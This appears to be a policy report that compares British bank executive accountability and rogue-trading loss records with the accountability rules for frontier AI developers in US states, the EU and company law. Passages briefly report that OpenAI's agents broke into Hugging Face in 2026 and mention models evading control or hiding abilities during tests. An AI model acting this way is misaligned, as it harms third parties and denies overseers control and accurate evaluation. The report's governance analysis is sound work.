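South Korea's law, the newest of the group, has required banks since 2024 to map each executive's responsibilities for internal controls. It followed a series of mis-selling and embezzlement scandals. Embezzlement, like rogue trading, is a form of internal fraud, so Korea may eventually provide a more direct test than Britain, where the regime grew out of other kinds of misconduct. But large frauds are rare, and a few years of Korean data will not be enough to show whether their absence is due to safer banking or luck.

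## Have rogue trading losses fallen?

The last loss of more than $1 billion that a bank attributed to a rogue trader came to light at UBS in September 2011. The regulators' measures or other changes in banking after the financial crisis may explain the fifteen years without another. Such losses were never common, so the gap may also be due to luck.

### Which losses count

The table lists the known losses that meet these conditions:

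- A bank, an investment bank or one of their subsidiaries bore the loss.
- It came from positions that an employee had no authority to hold on the bank's behalf.
- It was about $100 million or more at the time.
- The bank discovered it between January 1995 and early December 2026.

| Bank | Discovered | Loss | Where the trader worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | 1995 | £827 million ($1.3 billion) | Singapore |
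| Daiwa | 1995 | $1.1 billion | United States |
| Allfirst (Allied Irish Banks) | 2002 | $691 million | United States |
| Riječka Banka | 2002 | About $100 million | Croatia |
| National Australia Bank | 2004 | A$360 million ($277 million) | Australia |
| Calyon (Crédit Agricole) | 2007 | About $350 million | United States |
| Goldman Sachs | 2007 | $118 million | United States |
| Société Générale | 2008 | €4.9 billion (over $7 billion) | France |
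| Caisse d'Épargne | 2008 | About €750 million | France |
| UBS | 2011 | $2.3 billion | Britain |

The Australian figure comes from *NAB scandal highlights op risks in trading, yet again*, a Risk.net report on how the bank's loss estimate nearly doubled within two weeks. Caisse d'Épargne said its traders had exceeded their limits, but the trader it blamed denied wrongdoing. The French bank's loss was worth between $1.0 billion and $1.1 billion at 2008 exchange rates, so it may belong with the four that clearly exceeded $1 billion.

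The table is narrower than the official category, which the Federal Reserve defines to include deliberate misvaluation. A trader who misvalues a position he was allowed to hold is hiding an ordinary market loss, so the table omits losses at NatWest (1997), Bank of Montreal (2007) and Morgan Stanley (2008). It also omits WestLB's 2007 share-trading loss because it is unclear whether the traders exceeded their authority.

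JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss of 2012 is the hardest case. The "Whale" was Bruno Iksil, a London trader who built huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default. GlobalCapital's *JP Morgan Takes $2B Trading Loss* reports that the positions were held by the Chief Investment Office, which managed risk for the whole company, and that the press had written about them a month earlier. The chief executive first announced a loss of $2 billion and warned of another $1 billion, but the total exceeded $6 billion.

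Iksil's managers knew about the strategy and supported it, so he was not a rogue trader in the sense used here. The case could still be counted because the positions repeatedly broke risk limits and American prosecutors charged two of Iksil's colleagues with hiding losses, though they later dropped the charges. The main count leaves out the London Whale, but a second count includes it.

The table leaves out trading companies because most of the measures apply only to banks. The largest recent loss at a trading company was Mitsubishi's in 2019. According to *Op risk data*, a monthly column that ORX News supplies to Risk.net, a trader at Mitsubishi's subsidiary Petro-Diamond Singapore lost $320 million on unauthorised crude oil derivatives. The trader began in January of that year and disguised the trades as hedges.

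### How strong is the evidence of a fall?

All ten losses in the table date from the 17 years between 1995 and 2011, and none from the 15 years since. Suppose that such losses occur independently of each other and at a constant rate. Each then has a 17 in 32 chance of falling in the earlier period, and the chance that all four of the clear losses above $1 billion do so is:

(17 ÷ 32)⁴ ≈ 8%

Including the London Whale makes five losses, one of them in the later period. The chance of at most one later loss is:

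(17 ÷ 32)⁵ + 5 × (15 ÷ 32) × (17 ÷ 32)⁴ ≈ 23%

The same calculation for the other ways of counting gives very different answers.

| Losses counted | 1995–2011 | 2012–2026 | Chance of so few later losses at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $1 billion | 4 | 0 | 8% |
| Above $1 billion, with Caisse d'Épargne | 5 | 0 | 4% |
| Above $1 billion, with the London Whale | 4 | 1 | 23% |
| Above $1 billion, with both | 5 | 1 | 14% |
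| $100 million or more | 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| $100 million or more, with the London Whale | 10 | 1 | 1% |

The largest losses alone are too few to show whether rogue trading losses have fallen. Losses above the lower threshold give much better evidence of a fall, even though inflation has made that threshold easier to reach. A dollar bought about twice as much in 1995 as it does now.

These percentages still make the fall look more certain than it is. The losses were not fully independent, because turbulent markets expose hidden positions. Four of the ten came to light in 2007 and 2008. If those four count as a single episode, the chance for the full list rises from 0.2 to about 1.2 per cent. (Later turbulence did not have the same effect. Share prices collapsed in March 2020 without exposing a rogue trader at a bank on this scale.)

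Another problem is that the dividing year was not fixed in advance. It comes straight after the last loss, where the contrast is greatest. Somebody looking at the record at the end of 2007 would have seen no rogue trading loss above $1 billion for twelve years and might have concluded that banks had learned from Barings and Daiwa, but Société Générale announced its loss the following month.

One way to allow for this is to calculate how likely a gap of at least 15 years would be anywhere in the 32, not only at the end. If there are n losses, they divide the period into n + 1 gaps, each with the same chance of being that long. The probability is therefore close to (n + 1) × (17 ÷ 32)ⁿ, which is 40 per cent for the four largest losses and 2 per cent for all ten. A gap like the present one is unremarkable for losses above $1 billion but would still be surprising for losses above $100 million.

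The choice of starting year also biases the comparison towards showing a fall. The record begins in 1995 because Barings collapsed that year, so the earlier period was certain to include at least one loss. Excluding Barings raises the chance in the simple test from 8 to 15 per cent for the largest losses, and from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent for the full list.

The full list also gives a rough idea of how far the rate fell. If it had halved after 2011, the chance that all ten losses would come from the earlier period is about 2.6 per cent, or 8 per cent if 2007 and 2008 count as one episode. A fall of more than half fits the record better, if the list is reasonably complete.

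### Losses that nobody has counted

A trader may be hiding a large loss now. Daiwa's trader hid his losses for eleven years, and a fraud that began in 2022 may not surface until the 2030s. This delay biases the comparison less than one might expect, because the table uses the year of discovery for both periods. If frauds began at a steady rate and stayed hidden for about as long as before, banks would also discover them at a steady rate. But the lack of recent discoveries mostly reflects frauds that did not begin, or did not grow large, several years ago. It doesn't rule out a recent increase in fraud, and it would be misleading if traders had learned to hide losses for longer.

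Losses that banks discover but do not announce are a more serious gap. Goldman Sachs found its $118 million loss in December 2007, but the case became widely known only in 2012, when American regulators acted against the trader. A large bank can absorb such a sum without having to explain it to shareholders. The *ORX News* database also misses unannounced losses, because it draws only on public sources and does not check events with ORX's member banks. Goodhart quoted a warning from the Basel Committee in 2001 that public databases are biased towards larger losses and towards countries whose rules encourage disclosure. A fall in one country's recorded losses could therefore mean that its banks are disclosing fewer of them.

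Traders who break their limits and make money are even harder to count, because the bank has no loss to record if they close their positions in time. A count of losses therefore depends on market movements as well as on the number of rogue traders.

### What banks' own records add

Confidential records cover far more cases. The most detailed public breakdown is in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009). For the exercise, 119 banks from 17 countries supplied their internal loss records, and the Committee converted each bank's figures into yearly averages.

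In an ordinary year, internal fraud in trading and sales caused about 32 losses of €20,000 or more, totalling €145.8 million. These were 1 per cent of the losses in that line of business but 11 per cent of the money lost. The average was about €4.5 million, compared with about €0.4 million for other losses in trading and sales.

The €145.8 million figure evidently excludes Société Générale's loss. Even spread over ten years, that €4.9 billion loss would have added €490 million a year, more than three times the total for all 119 banks. Most of the banks supplied data only up to December 2007 or March 2008, and participation was voluntary. The category also includes theft and bribery, so the share due to rogue trading is unknown.

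The exercise therefore provides a baseline for measuring any fall, but no equally detailed public figure exists for later years. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) covers 79 banks from 2020 to 2025 and finds that total operational losses reached a five-year low in 2025. The breakdown by business line and event type appears only in the full report, which ORX supplies to members and sells to others.

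Total operational risk losses don't show whether rogue trading losses have fallen. ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* reports bank losses of €13.8 billion in one recent year, 42 per cent below the previous five-year average. It attributes the decrease largely to fewer losses from misconduct towards customers and from faulty transactions, and suggests that digital systems may have helped. A few events also make up a large share of each year's total. In 2021 the ten largest accounted for 29 per cent, according to Financial IT.

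Internal fraud has not disappeared. The largest bank losses that ORX (2026) lists for February 2026 include $64.3 million at IDFC First Bank in India, over an alleged employee fraud involving government-linked accounts. In October the Risk.net column *Op risk data* (2026) led with money laundering at the Swiss bank EFG, a voice-cloning fraud and cryptocurrency thefts. None of its headlines that month mentioned rogue trading.

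### Which causes fit the timing?

Several changes came within a few years of each other, and none of them fits the record perfectly as a sole cause.

| Change | Where and when | Evidence against it as the sole cause |
|---|---|---|
| Capital charge for operational risk | Europe, 2007–08 | Three of the ten losses came afterwards |
| Guidance on trading floors | EU, 2010–11 | Losses also stopped outside the EU |
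| SMCR | Britain, 2016 | The quiet period had begun four years earlier |
| Limits on banks' own-account trading | United States, 2015 | Losses also stopped elsewhere |
| Smaller trading books | Many large banks, after 2008 | Trading would have had to shrink by more than half |
| Electronic processing and surveillance | Most large banks, gradually | Macquarie's trader evaded electronic checks for 20 months |
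| Bonus rules | EU, 2011 and 2014 | The United States has no bonus cap, and losses stopped there too |

The SMCR is the easiest to rule out as the cause of the whole fall. No bank discovered a rogue trading loss above $100 million in the four years before the regime began, and none has done so since in France, Switzerland or the United States, which have no equivalent. The regime could still have helped to keep British losses low. But only two losses in the table, at Barings and UBS, are connected to Britain, and if the rate had been constant, the chance that both would fall in the earlier period is 28 per cent. Fifteen years without another such loss in Britain are therefore too likely to occur by chance to show whether the regime helped.

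The capital charge is also a poor explanation for any fall in losses, because it was already in force during the UBS fraud. Comparing countries shows little about the charge's effect. Since 2023, a bank's own losses have affected its charge in Canada but not in Australia, and neither country has had a large case in that time.

Guidance on trading floors fits the timing better, because the EU deadline passed shortly before the last loss in the table. The guidelines did not bind American or Swiss banks at home, but international banks often apply one set of controls everywhere. Every bank could also read the reports on Kerviel and Adoboli, and those cases may have influenced banks more than the guidelines did. Since the cases and the guidance reached banks at about the same time, comparing dates can't separate their effects.

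The Volcker rule, an American law named after the former central banker Paul Volcker, stops banks from betting with their own money for short-term profit. Congress passed it in 2010, and banks had to comply by July 2015. Some closed trading desks well before the deadline, so the rule could still be a cause of the fall in losses. Four of the ten traders in the table worked in the United States and six elsewhere. Losses stopped in both groups, which is better evidence against the rule as the cause than its timing. The rule also permits hedging and trading for customers, and rogue traders such as Adoboli have worked on desks that were supposed to do only that.

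A general reduction in trading could have affected all these countries. New international rules raised the capital that banks need for trading, and in October 2012 UBS announced that it would leave much of its bond trading business. The reverse had happened decades earlier. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* describes how currency dealing changed from an obscure business into a glamorous one by 1974, the year a dealer at the Swiss branch of a British bank lost £33 million. Scandals multiplied over the next fifteen years as banks came to depend more on trading profits. If losses rise and fall with the volume of trading, banks may have reduced them without controlling any trader better. But even if trading had halved, the quiet period would still be rather unlikely, so something else probably contributed.

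Technology has made some of the old methods harder to use. Since the financial crisis, regulators have required banks to send many private derivatives through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and keep their own record of each trade. European rules introduced in 2013 set deadlines for confirming derivatives that are not cleared, so an invented sale to another bank has less time to go unnoticed. Banks have also bought software that searches messages and trades for suspicious patterns, especially since the LIBOR scandal. These changes came gradually and in many countries at once, which is consistent with losses having fallen across many countries but makes the effect of the changes hard to date.

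Macquarie's loss was much smaller than those in the table, but quicker detection does not explain this, because the fraud lasted about as long as some of the earlier ones. Klein traded in fairly small markets, while Kerviel had a position of €50 billion by the end, according to Euromoney's *Rogue trader scandals*. Building a position of that size unnoticed may have become harder, even where false trades still get through.

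Pay rules are the least convincing explanation. The EU required banks to defer part of their bonuses from 2011 and capped them from 2014, and Britain abolished its cap in 2023. No large loss has followed in either place, so the difference in their rules is not yet evidence either way. It is also uncertain whether bonuses motivate rogue traders. Euromoney's *Trading losses* reports that a survey for SVB Syndicates, a Lloyd's of London underwriter, found that traders mostly wanted to cover losses, protect their jobs or save their pride. SVB was selling insurance against fraud committed without personal enrichment, so it had an interest in that finding, but Klein's account of his own motives agrees with it.

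Most of the banking measures did not apply to trading companies, but these companies went through the same changes in technology, so they offer another comparison. Besides Sumitomo and Petro-Diamond, the known cases above $100 million include the futures broker MF Global, which lost about $140 million in 2008, and the Common Fund, an American investment manager for colleges. The Common Fund lost about $128 million in 1995, according to The Irish Times' *Long list of losses due to traders' dubious activities*. Three of these four losses came before 2012 and one after. If the rate of losses had stayed constant, the chance of no more than one later loss would be 36 per cent, so the comparison cannot show whether trading companies improved less than banks did.

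Small losses would allow a much better test. At 32 cases a year, a lasting fall by half would stand out from ordinary variation within a year or two, whereas a change in the largest losses takes decades to detect. Supervisors could ask banks for every unauthorised trading loss above €20,000 since 2005, with the country, the date the trading began and the date of discovery. They could then check whether cases fell faster in Britain than elsewhere after 2016, or faster in Europe than elsewhere after 2011. The dates matter as much as the number of cases, because better controls may increase the number of recorded small losses by catching traders before their losses become large.

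## What are the heads of frontier AI developers personally answerable for today?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three American states and the EU have made rules for these companies, but none of the rules puts a named executive in charge of safety and penalises that person for failing. The company pays any fine. Executives face personal liability mainly under general law, which lets shareholders and some federal agencies act against those who ignore warnings, though shareholders rarely win.

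### What the three states require

California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but some duties don't begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

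Most of the duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with weapons such as biological ones, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or by evading human control. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, and must not make materially false statements about these risks or about following their frameworks.

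The table sets these laws beside the EU's code of practice.

| Rules | Must the company name anyone? | What must that person do? | Who can be penalised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Nothing | The large developer, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Three contacts | Receive official inquiries | The large developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
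| Illinois, SB 315 | Three contacts | Receive official inquiries | The large developer, with the same limits as in New York |
| EU code of practice | No, but it must allocate responsibilities internally | Oversee, manage, monitor or check the handling of risk | The company, if it breaches the EU's AI Act |

New York's contacts have little in common with senior managers under the SMCR. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's final text, does not require them to hold senior posts or know anything about safety. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. Officials therefore learn who owns the company and whom to contact, but not who decided to release a model. The engrossed Illinois bill, an earlier version of the text, requires the same details.

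New York and Illinois define a "person" to include an individual, so in theory someone who trained a large enough model alone could be a frontier developer. Running a company that trains models does not make its chief executive a frontier developer. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties.

A developer's framework must cover the internal governance practices that put it into effect, so the developer can still choose to name a responsible executive in it. Anthropic, for example, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023. If a framework promises that such an officer must approve every release, and the chief executive releases a model over the officer's objection, the company has broken its own framework. The attorney general can then seek a penalty from the company, but the chief executive pays nothing.

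The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for a bigger company. By contrast, when the FCA fined Macquarie, it started from 15 per cent of what the trading desk had earned.

### Audits and internal warnings

Illinois comes closest to examining who is in charge. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess its internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the law's requirements. An auditor could report that the head of safety lacks the authority to stop a release, and the developer would have to publish the report, with permitted redactions. The lead auditor must sign the report, but no executive of the developer has to sign anything similar.

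Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have introduced them in 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed the requirement.

California's most important provision for individual executives concerns whistleblowers. A large developer must let staff who work on safety risks report dangers anonymously inside the company. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law contain the same anonymous process, with the same monthly updates for the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine treats the Illinois process as an advance on California's approach. New York has no whistleblower provisions.

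These reports make it harder for executives to claim that nobody told them, a defence that Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained about, but they don't make it an offence to read a report and do nothing.

New York could add a personal duty without a new statute, because the office that runs the RAISE Act is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The department's cybersecurity rules already require a bank's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security to sign a yearly compliance statement. The RAISE Act lets the new office make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. The office might ask developers for a similar signature, although a developer could argue in court that the Act does not authorise this.

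### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework describing how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk (*Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code from the Future of Life Institute).

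Commitment 8 governs that allocation. A company can meet it by dividing the work as follows:

- A committee of the board oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- The executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their own work creates.
- Another executive, who does not run research or product development, supports and monitors them.
- Internal or external auditors check that the arrangements work.

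The company must also give these people enough staff, money and information. Keeping the monitoring executive out of product development serves the same purpose as keeping traders out of the back office.

This is the closest equivalent to an SMCR responsibilities map in the rules for AI developers. But the company can describe roles without identifying the people in them, and the code attaches no personal duty or penalty to a role. The European Commission can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it must show a breach of the AI Act because the code is not law. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

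### What company law asks of directors and officers

American company law does put a duty on individuals. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have held since the *Caremark* case of 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee their company. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) the state's Supreme Court described two ways to break this duty:

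1. The directors completely fail to set up any system for reporting problems to them.
2. They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring a serious warning.

In both cases the shareholder who sues has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Courts dismiss most such claims before trial. Delaware made them harder still in 2025, when it narrowed the company records that shareholders can demand before they sue.

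Some claims get past that stage, usually where the company's main product can kill people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. A similar suit followed the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, so directors may pay nothing even when a claim succeeds.

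In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery confirmed that officers, like directors, owe the duty of oversight. A head of human resources must watch for problems in his own department and report serious ones to his superiors, while a chief executive's duty covers the whole company. This resembles the SMCR's division of responsibility, but nobody records it in advance, and shareholders must prove bad faith.

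The duty is weaker for decisions that are dangerous but legal. When Citigroup's shareholders sued over its mortgage losses, the court dismissed the claim in 2009 because directors may take business risks that turn out badly. The new state laws could therefore matter more to executives than one would expect from the fines. Skipping a safety test was usually a business decision before SB 53, but it now breaks the law if the developer promised the test in its published framework. Directors who knowingly let a company break the law have no business-judgement defence.

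Suppose a board learns from a quarterly whistleblower report that staff skipped a promised test. The directors discuss it for five minutes and move on, and the model later helps cause $2 billion of damage, which the company has to pay for. Shareholders could point to a documented warning and a broken law, which would help a claim against the directors. If the directors had ordered an inquiry and accepted a poor answer, the claim would probably fail, because a feeble response is not bad faith. A regulator applying the SMCR's test could still argue that accepting the poor answer was unreasonable.

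Shareholders can also recover only the company's losses, and the money goes to the company. People outside the company who were hurt would need their own claim.

Federal law makes some executives personally answerable. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify its financial reports, and a knowingly false certificate can lead to ten years in prison. This duty does not cover the safety of an AI model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has occasionally held executives responsible for failings outside the accounts. After hackers took data on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, the FTC accused its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, of neglecting security despite an earlier incident. Its 2023 order binds him personally, requiring him to set up a security programme at certain companies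 he may run in future. The FTC could try to do the same to an AI executive, but it would have to rely on a general ban on unfair or deceptive conduct.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reports in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court against a company or its chief executive.

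The accord could still help or hurt directors facing shareholders' claims in Delaware. A board that sets up a safety committee can no longer be accused of having no system at all, the accusation that defeated Blue Bell's directors. But once the committee receives an auditor's criticism, the warning is on record, and its members would have to explain what they did about it. A company that boasted of following the accord while ignoring it might also face a claim for deception.

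### Proposals in Congress

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would go much further. Its sponsor says it would expose the heads of AI companies to prison. The seriousness of that threat depends on what a prosecutor would have to prove about the executive's state of mind, and existing laws differ widely on this.

Britain's offence of causing a bank to fail requires proof that the executive was aware of the danger. American food law allows executives to be convicted without such proof. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but his authority to prevent the problem was enough to convict him. His fine was $250. Under the same law, two egg company executives received three-month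 prison sentences after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors did not show that they had known about the contamination.

A law modeled on food safety law would give AI executives a strong reason to look for problems. It could also punish them for failures that experts did not know how to prevent, and this objection is more serious for AI than for rat infestations in a warehouse.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. Its earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), would have made large developers publish their safety frameworks and barred them from lying about their compliance. California enacted a similar law two months later.

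A federal law could also displace the state ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, though Illinois would do so only if those rules also required independent audits. A federal law that bound only companies could therefore remove the states' limited scrutiny of who is in charge.

### Where the SMCR already applies to AI

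In Britain, a bank's senior managers are already answerable for its use of AI. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the head of lending answers for the decisions and the head of operations for the technology. Since May 2024, the PRA has also expected large banks to make a senior manager responsible for managing the risks of their models, including AI models. Under earlier guidance, it also expects firms to identify the senior managers responsible for algorithmic trading.

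The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked in 2022 whether they should add a separate responsibility for AI. Their feedback statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023), made no policy proposals but reported that most respondents thought firms' existing governance and the SMCR were sufficient. The FCA took the same position in its *AI Update* (2024), explaining that any use of AI in a firm's business already falls within some senior manager's responsibilities. It has since said that it does not plan extra rules for AI.

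That seems right for banks, because a head of AI would share responsibility with the head of every department that used AI, and the SMCR discourages shared responsibilities. It is less certain what a senior manager must do to check an AI system. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance on this by the end of the year.

The regime covers only the bank's own executives. A bank executive who accepted an AI developer's assurances without checking them could be fined, as Carlos Abarca was at TSB. The developer's chief executive would not be, because selling a model to a bank does not make the seller a regulated firm. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if the financial system depends on it, and regulators can then set rules for the services it provides to banks. Those rules bind the supplier as a company but do not make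 its executives senior managers under the regime.

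## Would the British model work at a frontier AI developer?

Extending the SMCR to AI developers would take more than adding their chief executives to a list. The regime relies on six conditions that bank regulators can usually take for granted:

1. Firms need a licence, which the regulator can refuse or withdraw.
2. Supervisors can see what happens inside a firm.
3. The firm has to follow rules, and a regulator can prove when it breaks them.
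4. The industry broadly agrees on what a careful manager does.
5. Money can make good most of the harm.
6. The wrongdoer is junior to the executive who answers for him.

Legislation could create a licence, a supervisor and provable rules, but it can't create agreement about safe practice, undo a death or ensure that the wrongdoer will be a subordinate.

### Licences and the companies to cover

A bank that loses its licence has to close, and a banker the FCA bans can't work at any licensed firm. But AI developers generally need no licence to train or sell a model. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases on criteria it has not specified. If so, the government can already refuse permission in practice. But executives can't prepare to meet unpublished criteria, and blocking a model doesn't establish who in the company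 was careless.

A legislature could let courts fine AI executives or bar them from certain posts without licensing AI developers, though it would first have to decide which companies to cover. After Barings collapsed, the High Court disqualified three of its directors under general company law, which does not depend on a banking licence.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses of AI. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They think the usual test, the amount of computing used to train a model, is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, but was almost certainly trained with too little computing to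 meet the threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2024 California bill.

They also argue that some dangers don't come from a model. A developer might hire a saboteur, quietly abolish an internal safeguard, or let a rival state steal a valuable algorithm. They compare developers with banks, where a failure of internal processes can quickly make a safe product risky. The SMCR rests on similar reasoning, since it makes people answer for how they run part of a firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board as one possible requirement, but don't endorse it.

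A developer might try to avoid such a law by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among the five to ten American companies at the frontier. They have no good answer if dangerous abilities spread to models that many others can build. Personal accountability has the same limit, because penalising the heads of ten companies would not restrain a criminal using a model built by someone else.

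### Inside information and provable breaches

PRA supervisors can ask a named banker for documents at any time, whereas AI developers mostly choose what outsiders see. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. A supervisor would have chosen for itself which dates to examine. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the events leading to the breach had begun in May.

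This may improve, because Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) welcome the promise but point out that these evaluators will have no power to stop anything.

The duty of responsibility applies only after a firm has broken a rule, so inside information about a company that has broken none is of limited use to a regulator. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites a legal analysis which concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI even to report the Hugging Face breach.

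Slabe, a former lawyer, proposes a new offence for companies, modelled on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud. A developer would be guilty if its AI system caused harm above a set threshold, unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. If this offence were combined with the duty of responsibility, the company, which has the evidence, would have to prove its precautions, while the regulator would still have to prove an individual executive's fault. That would avoid the main legal objection to the reversed burden of proof that the British Parliament abandoned. Because the offence depends on serious harm, it would not cover near misses, but a rule requiring developers to keep test systems contained would cover them.

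### What would count as reasonable steps?

AI developers have fewer settled practices than bankers, who have known since Barings that the person who trades should not also settle the trades. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes many AI safety practices as nascent and assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information. It recommends starting with broad principles under close oversight and moving towards specific rules as regulators learn more.

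"Take reasonable steps" is a principle of this kind, so the British test fits their advice, but it would be hard to enforce at first. The tribunal in the Pottage case asked whether his decisions were within the range of reasonable ones, and that range is wide when experts disagree. An executive accused of releasing a model too early could probably find a respected researcher who would have released it too. Even in banking, MPs have asked the FCA to clarify what the test means for AI.

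Some precautions are already standard in other industries. A company should check that a sealed test system is sealed, and find out why any unexpected traffic is leaving it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a penalty on FIIG Securities, an Australian firm that had never tested its incident response plan. A regulator could hold AI executives to similar standards now, before researchers agree on harder questions such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test.

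### Harm that nobody can repair

ING covered Barings' losses, which kept depositors safe, but no payment could reverse deaths from a disease that someone made with a model's help. The threat of penalties after such a disaster would also be a weak deterrent.

Suppose an executive will gain $10 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model on time. Skipping the test adds a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if one happens, there is a 20 per cent chance that a regulator will penalise him for it. To cancel out his expected gain, the penalty would have to be:

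$10 million ÷ (0.01 × 0.2) = $5 billion

Few executives could pay that. If the regulator penalised skipped tests instead, and discovered half of them, $20 million would be enough.

Under the SMCR, the duty of responsibility requires a breach by the firm but not a loss, so a regulator could treat a near miss or a skipped test as seriously as a disaster. This would still not prevent harm from a reasonable decision. Somebody needs the power to delay irreversible releases until the checks are complete.

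### A responsibilities map for a developer

A simple map might look like this. The job titles are only examples, and each company would fit the responsibilities to its own structure.

| Responsibility | Holder | What the holder answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Head of research | Which models the company trains, and whether test systems are properly contained |
| Release | Head of product | Whether a model has passed the promised checks before customers receive it |
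| Security of model weights | Head of security | Protecting the files that make up a trained model, and detecting unauthorised activity on the company's computers |
| Internal use of models | Head of engineering | What the company's own models may do for staff, and what they can access |
| Incident reporting | Head of safety | Passing warnings to senior managers, and informing regulators and victims |
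| Independent challenge | Chief risk officer | Testing the other managers' decisions and reporting to the board |
| The company as a whole | Chief executive | Appointing capable people, giving them enough resources and checking their work |

The entry for internal use covers a danger that rules about releases would not. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets without offering it to customers.

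Many developers would have had trouble naming a chief risk officer on a responsibilities map. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the companies largely lacked executives dedicated to risk, and gave them a median score of zero for having a central risk function. Its ratings rely on what companies had published by late 2025, and some may have made appointments since. A responsibilities map would show a regulator such gaps before an incident.

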